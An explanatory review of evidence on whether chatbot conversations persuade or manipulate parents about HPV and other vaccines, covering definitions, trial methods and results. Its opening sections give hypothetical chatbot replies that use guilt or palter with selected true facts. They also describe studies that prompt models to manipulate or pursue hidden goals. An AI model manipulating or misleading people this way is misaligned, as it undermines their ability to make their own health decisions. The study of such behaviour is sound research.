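# How language models influence health and parental decisions: the evidence on persuasion and manipulation

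## What do persuasion and manipulation mean, and how are they measured?

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and writes replies to the text it receives. A chatbot is a language model that people can converse with. Nearly one in three Americans turns to AI tools for health information and advice, according to *How the U.S. Can Regulate AI Without Stifling Health Care Innovation*, an article from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Talking with a chatbot about health may change what someone believes about a treatment or what they do about it. Parents' decisions on childhood vaccination are the best-studied example.

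Human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex and causes almost all cervical cancer, which had 348,874 recorded deaths worldwide in 2022, according to *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The World Health Organization recommends the vaccine for girls aged 9 to 14, before they become sexually active, because it prevents infection but does not cure it. A mother who has read about side effects might still leave her twelve-year-old daughter's consent form unsigned for a month. Researchers would call this vaccine hesitancy, which *Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy* (Can Güvercin, Koçak and Aytekin, 2026) defines as delaying or refusing vaccination although it is available. Its causes include false beliefs and distrust of doctors, as well as cost and distance, which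 a conversation can't remove.

A mother asks a chatbot whether to sign the consent form for her daughter's HPV vaccine. The chatbot could explain what HPV does, why the age at vaccination matters, and that a sore arm is common but a serious reaction rare, and point her to pages where she can check all this. It could instead write that most HPV infections clear up without treatment, that cervical cancer usually takes decades to develop, and that some girls faint after the injection. These statements are all true, but the reply omits that the cancer comes from the infections that don't clear, so she would probably conclude that the vaccine guards against something trivial. Or the chatbot could write that a mother who really loved her daughter would have signed by now, and that she will have only herself to blame if the girl falls ill.

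### Reasons, pressure and false impressions

All of these replies are persuasion, which is an attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication, without force. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, which the person is free to examine and reject. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken the person's ability to decide for themselves. The appeal to guilt is manipulation even though it creates no false belief about the vaccine.

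Deception is manipulation that plants false beliefs. The reply about infections that clear up is an example, even though every sentence in it could pass a fact-check. Researchers call this paltering, which means misleading people by selecting or arranging accurate facts so that they suggest a false conclusion. Misinformation is false information, and it becomes disinformation when someone spreads it in order to mislead. Modi, Alex and colleagues point out in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (2026) that with language models, this intent lies with the person exploiting the system, not with the model.

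Intent also complicates the definition of manipulation. Philosophers have often defined it as influence that is both intentional and covert, but it is unclear whether a model intends anything. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulative outputs by their likely effect on a reader. Whether manipulation must be covert is harder to settle. Nothing about the guilt reply is hidden, and the mother may know that it is working on her feelings. El-Sayed and colleagues count such cases as manipulation, borrowing a distinction from bioethics between influence that bypasses reason and influence that sets an emotion against it. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) describes manipulation as covert exploitation of a person's reasoning, which, read strictly, would exclude the guilt reply. Two studies using different definitions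 can therefore report different amounts of manipulation in the same transcript.

Real messages also mix persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites solid evidence on exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. A vaccine leaflet can do much the same by combining accurate cancer figures with a frightening photograph.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of harm to explain why manipulation can be wrong even when it leads to a good decision. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to deliberate, and on the paper's account manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action goes against the person's own interests. If a mother consents to a useful vaccine for her daughter because someone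 made her feel guilty, the daughter benefits, but the mother has still suffered process harm. Rational persuasion can also lead to a bad outcome. For example, someone may use good reasons to persuade a parent to serve a child a nutritious meal when neither knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The distinction matters legally because the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Act would probably not prohibit using guilt to promote a recommended vaccine.

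The same model could produce any of the replies, depending largely on its system prompt, the instructions that its deployer writes and the user usually doesn't see. A health department might instruct it to answer from the national vaccination schedule, and a campaigner might instruct it to raise doubts, but the mother would see the same chat window. Safeguards are the training, instructions and filters meant to make a model refuse or correct harmful requests. Akbulut and colleagues varied only the system prompt to compare a model told to manipulate with one given only a hidden goal. They measured propensity, meaning how often the model used manipulative techniques, separately from efficacy, meaning how often people's beliefs or behaviour changed after talking to it. They call the second measure *persuasive* efficacy because a person who changes her mind may have responded to the honest parts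 of the conversation.

### From belief to vaccination

Suppose the mother ends the conversation convinced that the vaccine is safe. Her belief has changed, but she may still think that her daughter can wait, in which case her intention has not changed. Researchers usually measure intention by asking people to rate how likely they are to vaccinate, from 0 to 100. The next steps are making an appointment and then uptake, which is the vaccination itself.

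A parent who is willing to have a daughter vaccinated against HPV may not be able to afford it. In most of China, where Hou and colleagues ran their trial, families pay for the vaccine themselves, at US$48 a dose for the cheaper domestic kind and US$183 for an imported one. The daughter also has to agree, and clinics run out of stock or close before a parent's shift ends.

Several surveys show how many people who intend to get vaccinated actually do. *Association of the HPV vaccination intention‒behavior gap with ehealth literacy* reports that fewer than half of the Chinese female students who had intended to get the HPV vaccine received it, and that students with higher incomes or urban registration were more likely to follow through. *Factors associated with the transformation of intention into action in influenza vaccination* reports that 220 of 316 health workers who intended to have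 the influenza vaccine received it, as did 31 of 231 who did not intend to. That survey was cross-sectional, so whether people had been vaccinated may have affected the intentions they reported. *Video-based messages to reduce COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy and nudge vaccination intentions* has a stronger design, in which researchers asked 843 people about their intentions in early 2021 and followed up in May. By then, 75.0% of the willing and 13.2% of the hesitant reported being vaccinated.

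Intention predicts uptake, but the size of that association doesn't show how much uptake would rise if a chatbot raised intention. In the COVID-19 data, each extra point on a 0–10 intention scale went with a probability of vaccination about 8 percentage points higher. A chatbot that raises intention by a point can't be assumed to add 8 points of uptake, because the figure comes from comparing people who already differed in their circumstances as well as their intentions, and a chatbot changes only the intention. The psychologists Sheeran and Webb, whose work *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions* discusses, found that intention and behaviour correlate strongly but that raising an intention does not necessarily change the behaviour. Behaviour can also change without a rise in stated intention. In the trial by Hou and colleagues, appointments and vaccinations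 rose although stated willingness did not.

Intention scores are more reliable for judging which of two messages works better. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers had measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A message that raises intention to vaccinate more than another will therefore probably also raise uptake more, but a health department cannot use intention scores to work out how many more children it will vaccinate.

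### What a trial has to get right

Parents who seek out a vaccine chatbot are probably more interested in vaccination than other parents, so comparing the two groups would mistake an existing difference for an effect of the chatbot. Random assignment addresses this problem because, if chance alone decides who talks to the chatbot, the groups should be alike on average in everything else. Hou and colleagues assigned whole school classes rather than individual parents, which also helps keep the chatbot's advice from spreading to the comparison group through conversations between classmates' families.

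Participants in that comparison group, called the control group, get no intervention, an irrelevant one or the usual one. The choice can decide the result, because almost any clear information about HPV may look effective when compared with giving parents nothing. In a trial of HPV chatbots that Neil Sehgal and colleagues published in 2026, the control conditions therefore included government health pages as well as no message. Sehgal remarked in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* that with "a very weak control condition" a positive result would have come easily. Hou and colleagues used "usual care", meaning the vaccine promotion already under way locally. Their trial can show what a chatbot adds to that promotion, but not whether the effect comes from conversation or from extra information.

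Some people assigned to a chatbot never open it. Dropping them from the analysis would bring back self-selection, because only people who chose to use the chatbot would remain. Researchers therefore analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the chatbot. This is called intention-to-treat analysis, and it measures the effect of *offering* the chatbot, which is usually what a health service wants to know.

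Intention-to-treat analysis works fully only if researchers can measure the outcome for everyone they randomised. Attrition is the loss of participants before that measurement. If parents who dislike a chatbot's tone stop answering emails, those who remain will look more favourable to vaccination than the whole group was. Hou and colleagues randomised 3,304 parents but included only 2,671 in their intention-to-treat analysis, leaving out about a fifth. The losses were almost equal in the two groups, 19.3% with the chatbot and 19.0% without. This is reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have dropped out of each group.

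Results also depend on when researchers ask. A parent who has just finished talking to a pro-vaccine chatbot can guess which answer the researchers hope for, and may give it. Sehgal and colleagues asked again after 15 and 45 days. By then parents are no longer answering out of politeness, but the chatbot's effect has sometimes faded as well.

### Reading the numbers

Trials that measure intention often report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. Say that parents who used a chatbot average 60 on the intention score and control parents average 50, with a standard deviation of 20. Then

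*d* = (60 − 50) / 20 = 0.5.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average parent in the chatbot group scored higher than about 69% of the control group. *d* depends on the spread of scores as much as on the difference between the groups. If the trial had recruited only hesitant parents with similar scores, and the standard deviation had been 10, the same 10-point difference would have given *d* = 1. A larger *d* in one trial than in another therefore does not necessarily mean that more people changed their minds.

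Uptake is a yes-or-no outcome, and researchers often report such outcomes using an odds ratio. Suppose 20 of 100 parents in the chatbot group vaccinate their child, compared with 10 of 100 in the control group. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, in the chatbot group and 10 to 90, or 0.11, in the control group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25, which slightly overstates the effect, since the chance of vaccination has doubled. The overstatement is larger when the outcome is common. If 80 of 100 parents vaccinate in the chatbot group and 60 of 100 in the control group, the odds ratio is 2.67, but the chance of vaccination is only a third higher.

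Either figure normally comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data. If the range for *d* includes 0, or the range for an odds ratio includes 1, the trial has not clearly shown a difference.

### Ratings, attempts and simulated users

Randomised trials with real people are slow, and some of the most important ones would be unethical, such as trying to talk parents out of vaccinating their children to see how many are persuaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this ethical difficulty among the reasons evidence on AI manipulation in realistic settings remains thin. Researchers have therefore turned to cheaper and safer measures.

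One method is to ask people to rate what a model wrote. For example, Can Güvercin and colleagues had nine medical experts score ChatGPT's answers to 20 vaccine questions from 1 to 10 on criteria such as accuracy and clarity. Such scores can show whether a parent would receive good information, but not whether she would act on it. Other studies ask readers how persuasive they find a message, but researchers disagree about whether these ratings show which messages persuade more. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes the dispute. People who rate a message highly tend to change more, but critics answer that this correlation is between people, not between messages. If some parents both like leaflets and are easily persuaded by them, the parents who give higher ratings will also change more, even when the lower-rated leaflet persuades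 more parents overall. Defenders of the ratings can point to a randomised study in which higher-rated anti-vaping advertisements led to lower susceptibility to vaping later.

Ratings of the chatbot are an even less reliable measure of persuasion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality in conversations about giving to charity. Participants' trust and empathy changed, but their donations did not change consistently.

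A second kind of test measures whether a model will try to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instructed models to argue for 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to incitement to violence. A second model played a sceptical user, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The argument for counting attempts is that an attempt that fails with one person may work on another, and a model can make millions of them at little cost. Such a test can reveal gaps in a model's safeguards, but it doesn't estimate how many people would be convinced.

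Researchers often estimate persuasion without human subjects by having a language model play a person and report whether its opinion changed. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested how realistic these simulations are. The study recorded the opinions of 391 people in the UK before and after they read three online comments on a topic, then had six models imitate each participant individually. The simulated participants changed their opinions more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts, and drifted towards neutral positions. The models also could not predict which comments people had found convincing, which is a serious problem if they are used to test arguments. Giving the models a participant's age, background and personality made no consistent difference. Giving them the participant's real starting opinion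 helped, but a fully simulated study does not have that information.

Better simulators may be possible. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes one that keeps an explicit estimate of the simulated person's beliefs and updates it after every message. It scored 81 for resemblance to human behaviour, compared with 80 for a human reference and 64 for ordinary prompted models.

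Most automated tests still use the ordinary kind, or have a model act as judge, and their results depend heavily on the choice of test. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models and compared the rankings. The average agreement among the eight reliable tests was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was low partly because the researchers scored refusals as zero, so a capable model that declines to play a con artist ranks beside one that plays the part badly. Leaving out the refusals raised agreement somewhat, but the manipulation tests still didn't match one another or the tests of rational persuasion. Seven different models came first on at least one test, and Claude-Fable-5.1 came first on two and last on another.

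## Can a chatbot make people more willing to vaccinate their children or themselves?

People who have just talked with a chatbot about a vaccine tend to rate themselves more likely to get it than people who received no message. Official leaflets had a similar effect in the two HPV trials that also tested them. Where researchers asked again weeks later, much of the increase had disappeared.

### Minutes after the conversation

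*Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports the most demanding of these trials, and *JAMA Network Open* published the full analysis in June 2026. Between March and May 2025, the researchers recruited 1,297 parents online, mostly in the US and the UK, with a few in Canada. Each had a child old enough for the HPV vaccine who had not received it, or whose vaccination status the parent didn't know. On average, the parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100. When they rated how much various reasons for waiting mattered to them, they gave 70 out of 100 to side effects and 65 to the child not being sexually active.

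The researchers randomly divided the parents into four groups of about 324. One group got no message, and another read HPV pages from their own country's health agency. The other two groups talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers instructed in a system prompt to persuade parents to have their child vaccinated. The prompt included the reason for hesitating that the parent had rated highest in an earlier survey. The researchers also instructed the model to open with that worry, ask about others and correct any false beliefs. The "default" chatbot wrote in the model's usual style, while the "conversational" chatbot had one extra instruction, to keep its replies informal and no longer than three sentences. Parents who read the pages or used a chatbot had to spend at least three minutes doing so.

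The conversations were often practical. One parent had thought schools gave the vaccine and wrote that nobody had offered it to their daughter. The chatbot suggested asking the school or a doctor, explained how to arrange an appointment and, when the parent asked, described the side effects.

All three interventions raised intention scores. The table gives each group's difference from the parents who got no message, in points on the 0–100 scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

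| Group | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official materials | 13.48 (9.18 to 17.77) | 6.10 (2.35 to 9.84) | 5.88 (2.09 to 9.67) |
| Default chatbot | 12.13 (7.56 to 16.70) | 3.28 (−0.35 to 6.91) | 3.71 (−0.05 to 7.46) |
| Conversational chatbot | 8.42 (4.31 to 12.53) | 3.82 (0.31 to 7.33) | 2.96 (−0.66 to 6.58) |

The immediate differences correspond to Cohen's *d* of 0.53 for the official materials, 0.48 for the default chatbot and 0.33 for the conversational one. These effects are sizeable for an intervention lasting a few minutes, but parents' intentions were low to begin with. Among those who answered straight afterwards, the average score was 27 with no message, 40 with the default chatbot and 43 with the official materials. The typical parent had moved from "very unlikely" to "fairly unlikely". Only intentions to vaccinate against HPV rose, not those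 for influenza or COVID-19, and neither chatbot reduced general hesitancy about childhood vaccines.

H. G. Xu and colleagues found gains of a similar size in a much larger trial, reported in the preprint *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*. In October 2025 they recruited 7,368 Americans whose intention to vaccinate a child against HPV was below 75 out of 100. Some participants talked with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which tried to persuade them. Others read a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The control group chatted with the same model about an unrelated topic, so if merely chatting with an AI system makes people more agreeable, the difference between the two chat groups will not include that effect.

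Compared with the unrelated chat, the conversation about HPV raised intentions to vaccinate by 9.73 points for sons (95% confidence interval 6.89 to 12.56) and 7.72 points for daughters (4.98 to 10.46). The brochure raised them by 8.04 points for sons (4.83 to 11.25) and 5.51 for daughters (2.52 to 8.50).

Some of these participants had no children yet. They were answering about a vaccination at least nine years away, so they could raise their score without facing a real decision. A rise from 30 to 40 is more informative when it comes from a parent who has a consent form to sign. The trial by Sehgal and colleagues included only parents who could act on their answer within the year.

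### Why a leaflet is a harder test than nothing

A parent who talks with a chatbot about HPV gets facts about the virus, a reminder that the child is old enough for the vaccine, several minutes to think about it, and replies to their own questions. A good leaflet provides all of these except the replies. Comparing the chatbot with no message therefore measures the combined effect of all four, while comparing it with a leaflet comes closer to isolating what the conversation adds.

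The two comparisons therefore answer different practical questions. In a district where parents receive no information about HPV, improving on no information is a good reason to offer a chatbot. But most health departments already have a web page, and a chatbot that is only as effective as that page may not be worth the cost of running and supervising it. Weak controls are also a problem outside vaccine research. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, the plan for a review of such trials in health care, warns that researchers often compare an engaging chatbot with minimal education, which can bias the estimated effect.

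In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, the default chatbot did 1.35 points worse than the official materials, with a confidence interval from about 6 points worse to 3 points better. The trial found no advantage for the default chatbot, though a small one is still possible. The conversational chatbot did clearly worse than the materials, by 5.05 points (0.69 to 9.41).

That last result surprised the researchers, who had expected a more conversational style to engage parents more. One possible explanation is that the parents received less information. The conversational chatbot wrote about 370 words per conversation, while the default one wrote about 820 and the official materials contained between 589 and 680. The extra instruction changed both the tone and the amount of text, so the trial can't separate their effects. A conversational chatbot that wrote more might have done as well as the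 others.

Parents rated the default chatbot as more empathetic than the official materials and chose to spend 69 seconds longer with it on average, but they ended up no more willing to vaccinate. As in the charity experiments in *Sensed but Not Told*, a warmer impression of the chatbot did not bring a larger change in people's intentions.

In the trial by Xu and colleagues, the chatbot's lead over the CDC brochure was 1.7 points for sons and 2.2 for daughters. Neither lead was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Sehgal and colleagues cite the same preprint as evidence that a chatbot can beat a brochure, but they were reading an earlier version, which reported leads of 4 points for sons and 3.5 for daughters. That version was titled *Personalized Dialogues with AI Effectively Address Parents' Concerns about HPV Vaccination*, and the current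 title no longer includes a claim of effectiveness. The earlier version was online by April 2025, and the participants in the current version joined in October, so the current figures come from new people rather than a recalculation of the old ones.

The newer figures are still compatible with the older ones. The reported significance levels imply that the chatbot's true result in the October sample could be anywhere from about 1 point behind the brochure to 5 points ahead, a range that includes the earlier estimates. Either no lead or a lead of two or three points would fit both the October results and those of the default chatbot in the three-country trial.

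Time spent may explain part of the earlier advantage. According to Sehgal and colleagues, participants in the earlier version had to look at the brochure for only one minute, while chatbot conversations lasted an average of twelve. A test of whether dialogue persuades better than text should give both the same amount of time. But a health department might reasonably argue that a chatbot is useful because people will willingly spend twelve minutes with it and would never spend that long with a brochure.

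The equal three-minute minimum in the three-country trial raises the same concern. Parents there could not skip the official materials, and in the sample the researchers first analysed, 265 of 271 readers reported reading them carefully. Few parents who visit a government web page will spend three minutes on it. The trial therefore shows how the text affects people who read it, but not how many would read it. The chatbot results have the same limitation, since nobody knows how many hesitant parents would open a chatbot unprompted.

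A third trial did find that a chatbot worked better than written material. In *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*, 743 people sceptical of vaccines either read a fact sheet that debunked myths about COVID-19 vaccines or exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT. The conversation reduced their confidence in their sceptical beliefs by 6.4% and their intention to refuse a COVID-19 vaccine by 4.3%, whereas the fact sheet changed each by less than 1.9%. Both reduced agreement with specific pieces of misinformation by more than 6%, but neither changed broader scepticism about vaccines.

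The kind of text used for comparison may explain the difference from the HPV trials. A sheet that debunks myths helps only readers who believe those myths, while the official HPV pages mostly explain what the vaccine prevents and how well it works. *Repeated information of benefits reduces COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy* provides some independent evidence that this matters. In this 2021 German experiment, which didn't involve AI, researchers sent people emails for several weeks after a survey. Emails about the benefits of vaccination made people 27% more likely than the control group to take action towards getting vaccinated, while emails debunking myths had no significant effect. ChatGPT may therefore have been compared with a less persuasive text in the COVID-19 trial than GPT-4o was in the HPV trial.

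Plain information is a credible alternative to a chatbot, though the evidence for it is mixed. *Interventions Addressing Vaccine Hesitancy in the WHO European Region*, a review of 59 experiments in Europe and North America, concluded that approaches based on information and motivation generally worked best, but it judged only 14 of the experiments to have a low risk of bias. A 2024 meta-analysis of 88 trials by Liu, Durantini and colleagues found that giving information and correcting misinformation had no detectable effect on vaccination rates. If both are right, a chatbot that only matches a good leaflet might make more people intend to vaccinate but do little to increase how many actually do.

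The trials also differ in when participants gave their first rating. In the earlier trial by Xu and colleagues, participants rated their intention, used the chatbot or brochure, and rated their intention again in a single session. Sehgal and colleagues left at least a week, and typically two, between the first rating and the conversation, so that parents were less likely to remember their old answer and adjust it. This should reduce the pressure to please but can't remove it, because parents still gave the second rating straight after the conversation.

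GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, and none of these comparisons shows how a newer model would perform against the same leaflets.

### How long the change lasts

In the three-country trial, the gains fell by more than half in every group within 15 days, then changed little over the following month. The decline looks steeper in Cohen's *d* than in points. For the official materials, *d* fell by about two-thirds, from 0.53 to 0.17, partly because the researchers divided the gain by a larger spread of scores at the later date.

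At 45 days, only the official materials still showed a clear advantage over no message. Penn Engineering reported that parents who had read the materials expressed a higher intention to vaccinate at that point than those who had used a chatbot. The estimated difference was 2.2 points over the default chatbot and 2.9 over the conversational one, but both confidence intervals include zero. The default chatbot's gain over no message, 3.71 points, narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect of the chatbots may therefore have persisted too, at a smaller size.

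The results also depended on which participants were analysed. The 2025 preprint by Sehgal and colleagues included only the 930 parents who had passed a series of quality checks. In that sample, the materials outperformed the conversational chatbot by a significant 5.6 points at 45 days. With all participants included, the gap fell to 2.9 points. At 15 days, the conversational chatbot had a significant effect with all participants included, but not in the preprint.

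The follow-up figures also depend on how the researchers scored parents who had already vaccinated their child, 63 of them by day 15 and 82 by day 45. The survey did not ask these parents about their intention, so the researchers gave them a score of 100. That is sensible, because they were no longer undecided, but it mixes behaviour into a measure of willingness. When the researchers counted only parents who had not yet vaccinated their child, the default chatbot's gain at 45 days fell from 3.71 points to only 1.48, and the gain from the materials fell from 5.88 to 4.05.

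In the COVID-19 trial, *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*, the drop in intention to refuse the vaccine had also shrunk after a month. Xu and colleagues had a larger sample but measured intentions only before and after the conversation, so we can't tell from their study whether any change lasted.

It is not surprising that the effect of a single short conversation fades. Parents go back to the same friends and social media feeds, and nothing in these trials reminded them of what they had read. In the German experiment, a single exposure to information did not raise intentions; only weeks of repeated emails about benefits did. A chatbot could easily repeat its message or answer new worries as they come up. Hou and colleagues gave parents in China two weeks of access instead of a few minutes, and their trial is the one in which vaccinations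 and appointments rose.

In the three-country trial, Sehgal and colleagues found no significant effect of any intervention on parent-reported vaccination. At 45 days, the odds ratio against no message was 1.72 for the default chatbot (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 3.31), 1.14 for the conversational chatbot (0.56 to 2.29) and 1.57 for the official materials (0.82 to 3.03). These intervals are too wide to show whether the interventions had an effect. For the default chatbot, the interval runs from slightly lower odds of vaccination to more than three times the odds. The researchers had planned for 431 parents in each group but recruited about 324, and vaccination was rare in every group. Hardly any American parents clicked on a link to make a vaccine appointment, and none did in the group that had read the official materials.

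Forty-five days may also be too short to arrange a vaccination, especially one that requires a visit to a paediatrician. Sehgal and colleagues suspect that practical obstacles played a part. They cite a similar result in cancer screening, where a chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test at home but not to have a colonoscopy, which involves preparation and a hospital visit.

### Who dropped out and who was counted

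In the three-country trial by Sehgal and colleagues, immediate intention scores are missing for 19% of the parents assigned to each chatbot, compared with 13% of those assigned to the official materials and 10% of those who got no message. Some of these scores are missing for reasons unrelated to the chatbots, because the researchers assigned parents to groups before inviting them to the second survey, and 53 of the 648 in the chatbot groups never opened it. Another 76 opened it but left no usable transcript, in some cases because they quit before the chatbot had started. The instructions warned that a reply could take up to 30 seconds, and some parents may have left because the page was slow or broken, before they read anything about HPV.

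These losses would make the chatbots look more persuasive than they were if the parents who left were the hardest to persuade. Across all four groups, the parents without a score started with about the same intention as the others (26.6 versus 27.6). But they were slightly more hesitant about childhood vaccines in general and less likely to use AI several times a week.

To keep all 1,297 parents in the analysis, the researchers estimated missing scores from what they knew about each parent. They did this 50 times, using different plausible values each time, and combined the results. The method works if parents who left would have responded much like parents with the same recorded characteristics who stayed. That assumption would fail for a parent who left because they dislike talking to machines.

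If nobody who dropped out had changed their mind, a rough calculation puts the average gain at about 10 points for the default chatbot instead of 12, and about 12 for the official materials instead of 13.5. The chatbot would still do much better than no message, but it would fall slightly further behind the official materials.

The main analysis of 2026 includes everyone the researchers randomised, which was a change of plan. Before collecting data, they had registered a plan to exclude people who failed attention checks or finished implausibly fast. For the 2025 preprint they applied those exclusions and several they had not registered, such as dropping parents who had technical problems, were flagged as likely bots by an automated test, or gave different initials for their child in different surveys. This left 930 parents. In 2026 the researchers report the results for this smaller sample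 as a check.

This departure from the registered plan is easy to defend. Technical problems with a chatbot occur mainly in the chatbot groups, so excluding the people who had them undoes some of the balance that randomisation created. Departures deserve suspicion because researchers can use them to pick the more flattering result, but the immediate results here barely depend on the choice. In the sample of 930, the gains were 12.3 points for the materials, 10.3 for the default chatbot and 7.1 for the conversational one, the same order as before.

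Dropout followed a different pattern in the American trial by Xu and colleagues. In the chatbot group, 11.9% of participants dropped out, compared with 14.2% in the brochure group, a difference that was not significant. Only 5.1% dropped out of the control group, which had an unrelated chat. Apparently, information about HPV vaccination made some people leave. Uneven dropout therefore probably did not distort the comparison between chatbot and brochure much, but it may have distorted the comparison with the control group more. The conclusions held when the researchers repeated their analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original intention.

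### Were the chatbots accurate?

A chatbot could raise people's intention to vaccinate by exaggerating a vaccine's benefits or hiding its side effects, so researchers in both HPV trials checked what the models had written. Sehgal and colleagues had a clinician review 50 chatbot replies, drawn at random from those another model had labelled as rich in evidence. The clinician found all 50 accurate and appropriate. This suggests that errors were not common, but finding no errors in 50 replies is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

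Xu and colleagues checked far more claims, but used a less authoritative checker, a separate AI model with web search. It scored all 15,559 claims that GPT-4 Turbo had made from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The mean score was 95.4 and the median was 100. The checker classed 0.4% of the claims, about 60, as medically inaccurate, but it may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-4 Turbo. Scoring claims individually also can't reveal paltering, such as a reply that leaves out every drawback of a vaccine.

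### Whose minds change

An average gain of 10 points could come from small changes in everyone or large changes in a few people. Xu and colleagues found that the chatbot was significantly more likely than the brochure to produce large increases, such as those above 30 points. If this result holds, conversation may suit people with one specific worry that a general brochure doesn't address, and a chatbot might be more useful to a health service than the average suggests. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial. With many possible cut-offs, some are likely to favour the chatbot by chance, so the finding needs to be tested in a new trial with the cut-off set in advance.

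Distrust seems to limit what a chatbot can do. In the COVID-19 trial, ChatGPT had its strongest effect on people who doubted that the vaccines worked and only a limited effect on people who mistrusted institutions. This makes sense, because doubts about effectiveness are partly about facts, which a chatbot can supply. Someone who believes that health agencies lie has little reason to accept their figures from a chatbot.

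Sehgal and colleagues saw no such pattern with HPV. The effects did not differ clearly by political orientation, religiosity, trust in AI or any of ten other characteristics, and their preprint also found no sign that trust in public health institutions mattered. They caution that the trial was too small to detect such differences. Distrust could also matter much less for HPV vaccination than for COVID-19 vaccination because it is less politically divisive, which is partly why the researchers chose it.

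All of these participants had volunteered for online research, and most parents in the three-country trial were already somewhat familiar with AI. Parents in a clinic may trust doctors more and chatbots less, or have less patience for either. Researchers at the University of Maryland plan to test an HPV chatbot in both settings, according to Maryland Today's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence*. One trial will compare it with a CDC pamphlet among parents across the US. The other will take place in Baltimore clinics, including paediatricians' offices, where parents who change their minds could have their child vaccinated during the same visit.

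## Do conversations with chatbots lead to more vaccinations?

Several chatbots have raised vaccination rates in randomised trials, but most of them also helped people find a clinic, choose a date or remember to go. The best evidence on language models comes from the trial by Hou and colleagues in Chinese schools. After two weeks, 7.1% of parents who had access to a chatbot had booked an HPV vaccination for their daughter or had her vaccinated, compared with 1.8% of the control group. Most of that difference was in bookings rather than completed vaccinations. Sehgal and colleagues, whose participants talked with a chatbot once for a few minutes, found no clear effect on vaccination.

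### Two weeks with a chatbot

In the first half of 2024, Hou and colleagues recruited parents of girls aged 12 to 15 from 180 classes at ten middle schools in a Shanghai district and in urban and rural Anhui Province. None of the girls had received the vaccine or had an appointment for it. The researchers gave the chatbot to parents in 90 randomly chosen classes, and the other parents got usual care.

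The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and drew on a database that the researchers compiled from Chinese health authorities. Public health experts checked each entry. When a parent asked a question, the system looked up relevant passages and GPT-4 wrote a reply based on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The database covered the vaccine's safety, common rumours about it, prices, clinic locations and how to book. Parents could choose an "expert" persona, which gave detailed replies with references, or a warmer "nurse". After six public health professionals and 20 parents tried an early version, the researchers added a list of ready-made questions.

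Parents could open the chatbot at any time in a browser or in the messaging app WeChat, and coordinators sent them the link every four days. They typically logged in once. The median session lasted only 2.9 minutes, but the median parent asked 12 questions. Many probably tapped the ready-made questions, since it would be hard to type that many and read the answers in so little time.

### Bookings and vaccinations

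The table shows what had happened by the end of the two weeks.

| Outcome | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual care (1,377 parents) |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Vaccination booked | 75 (5.8%) | 24 (1.7%) |
| Either of these | 92 (7.1%) | 25 (1.8%) |
| Parent consulted a health professional about it | 635 (49.1%) | 242 (17.6%) |
| Parent willing to vaccinate, before | 961 (74.3%) | 993 (72.1%) |
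| Parent willing to vaccinate, after | 917 (70.9%) | 937 (68.1%) |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, parents offered the chatbot were 3.85 times as likely to have booked or vaccinated (95% confidence interval 2.48 to 5.97). The absolute difference was 5.3 percentage points, or about one extra booking or vaccination for every 19 parents offered the chatbot. For vaccinations alone, the difference was 1.24 points, or one extra vaccination per 81 parents. This last estimate is based on only 18 vaccinations, so a small change in their number would alter it substantially. With five fewer in the chatbot group, it would have been one per 117.

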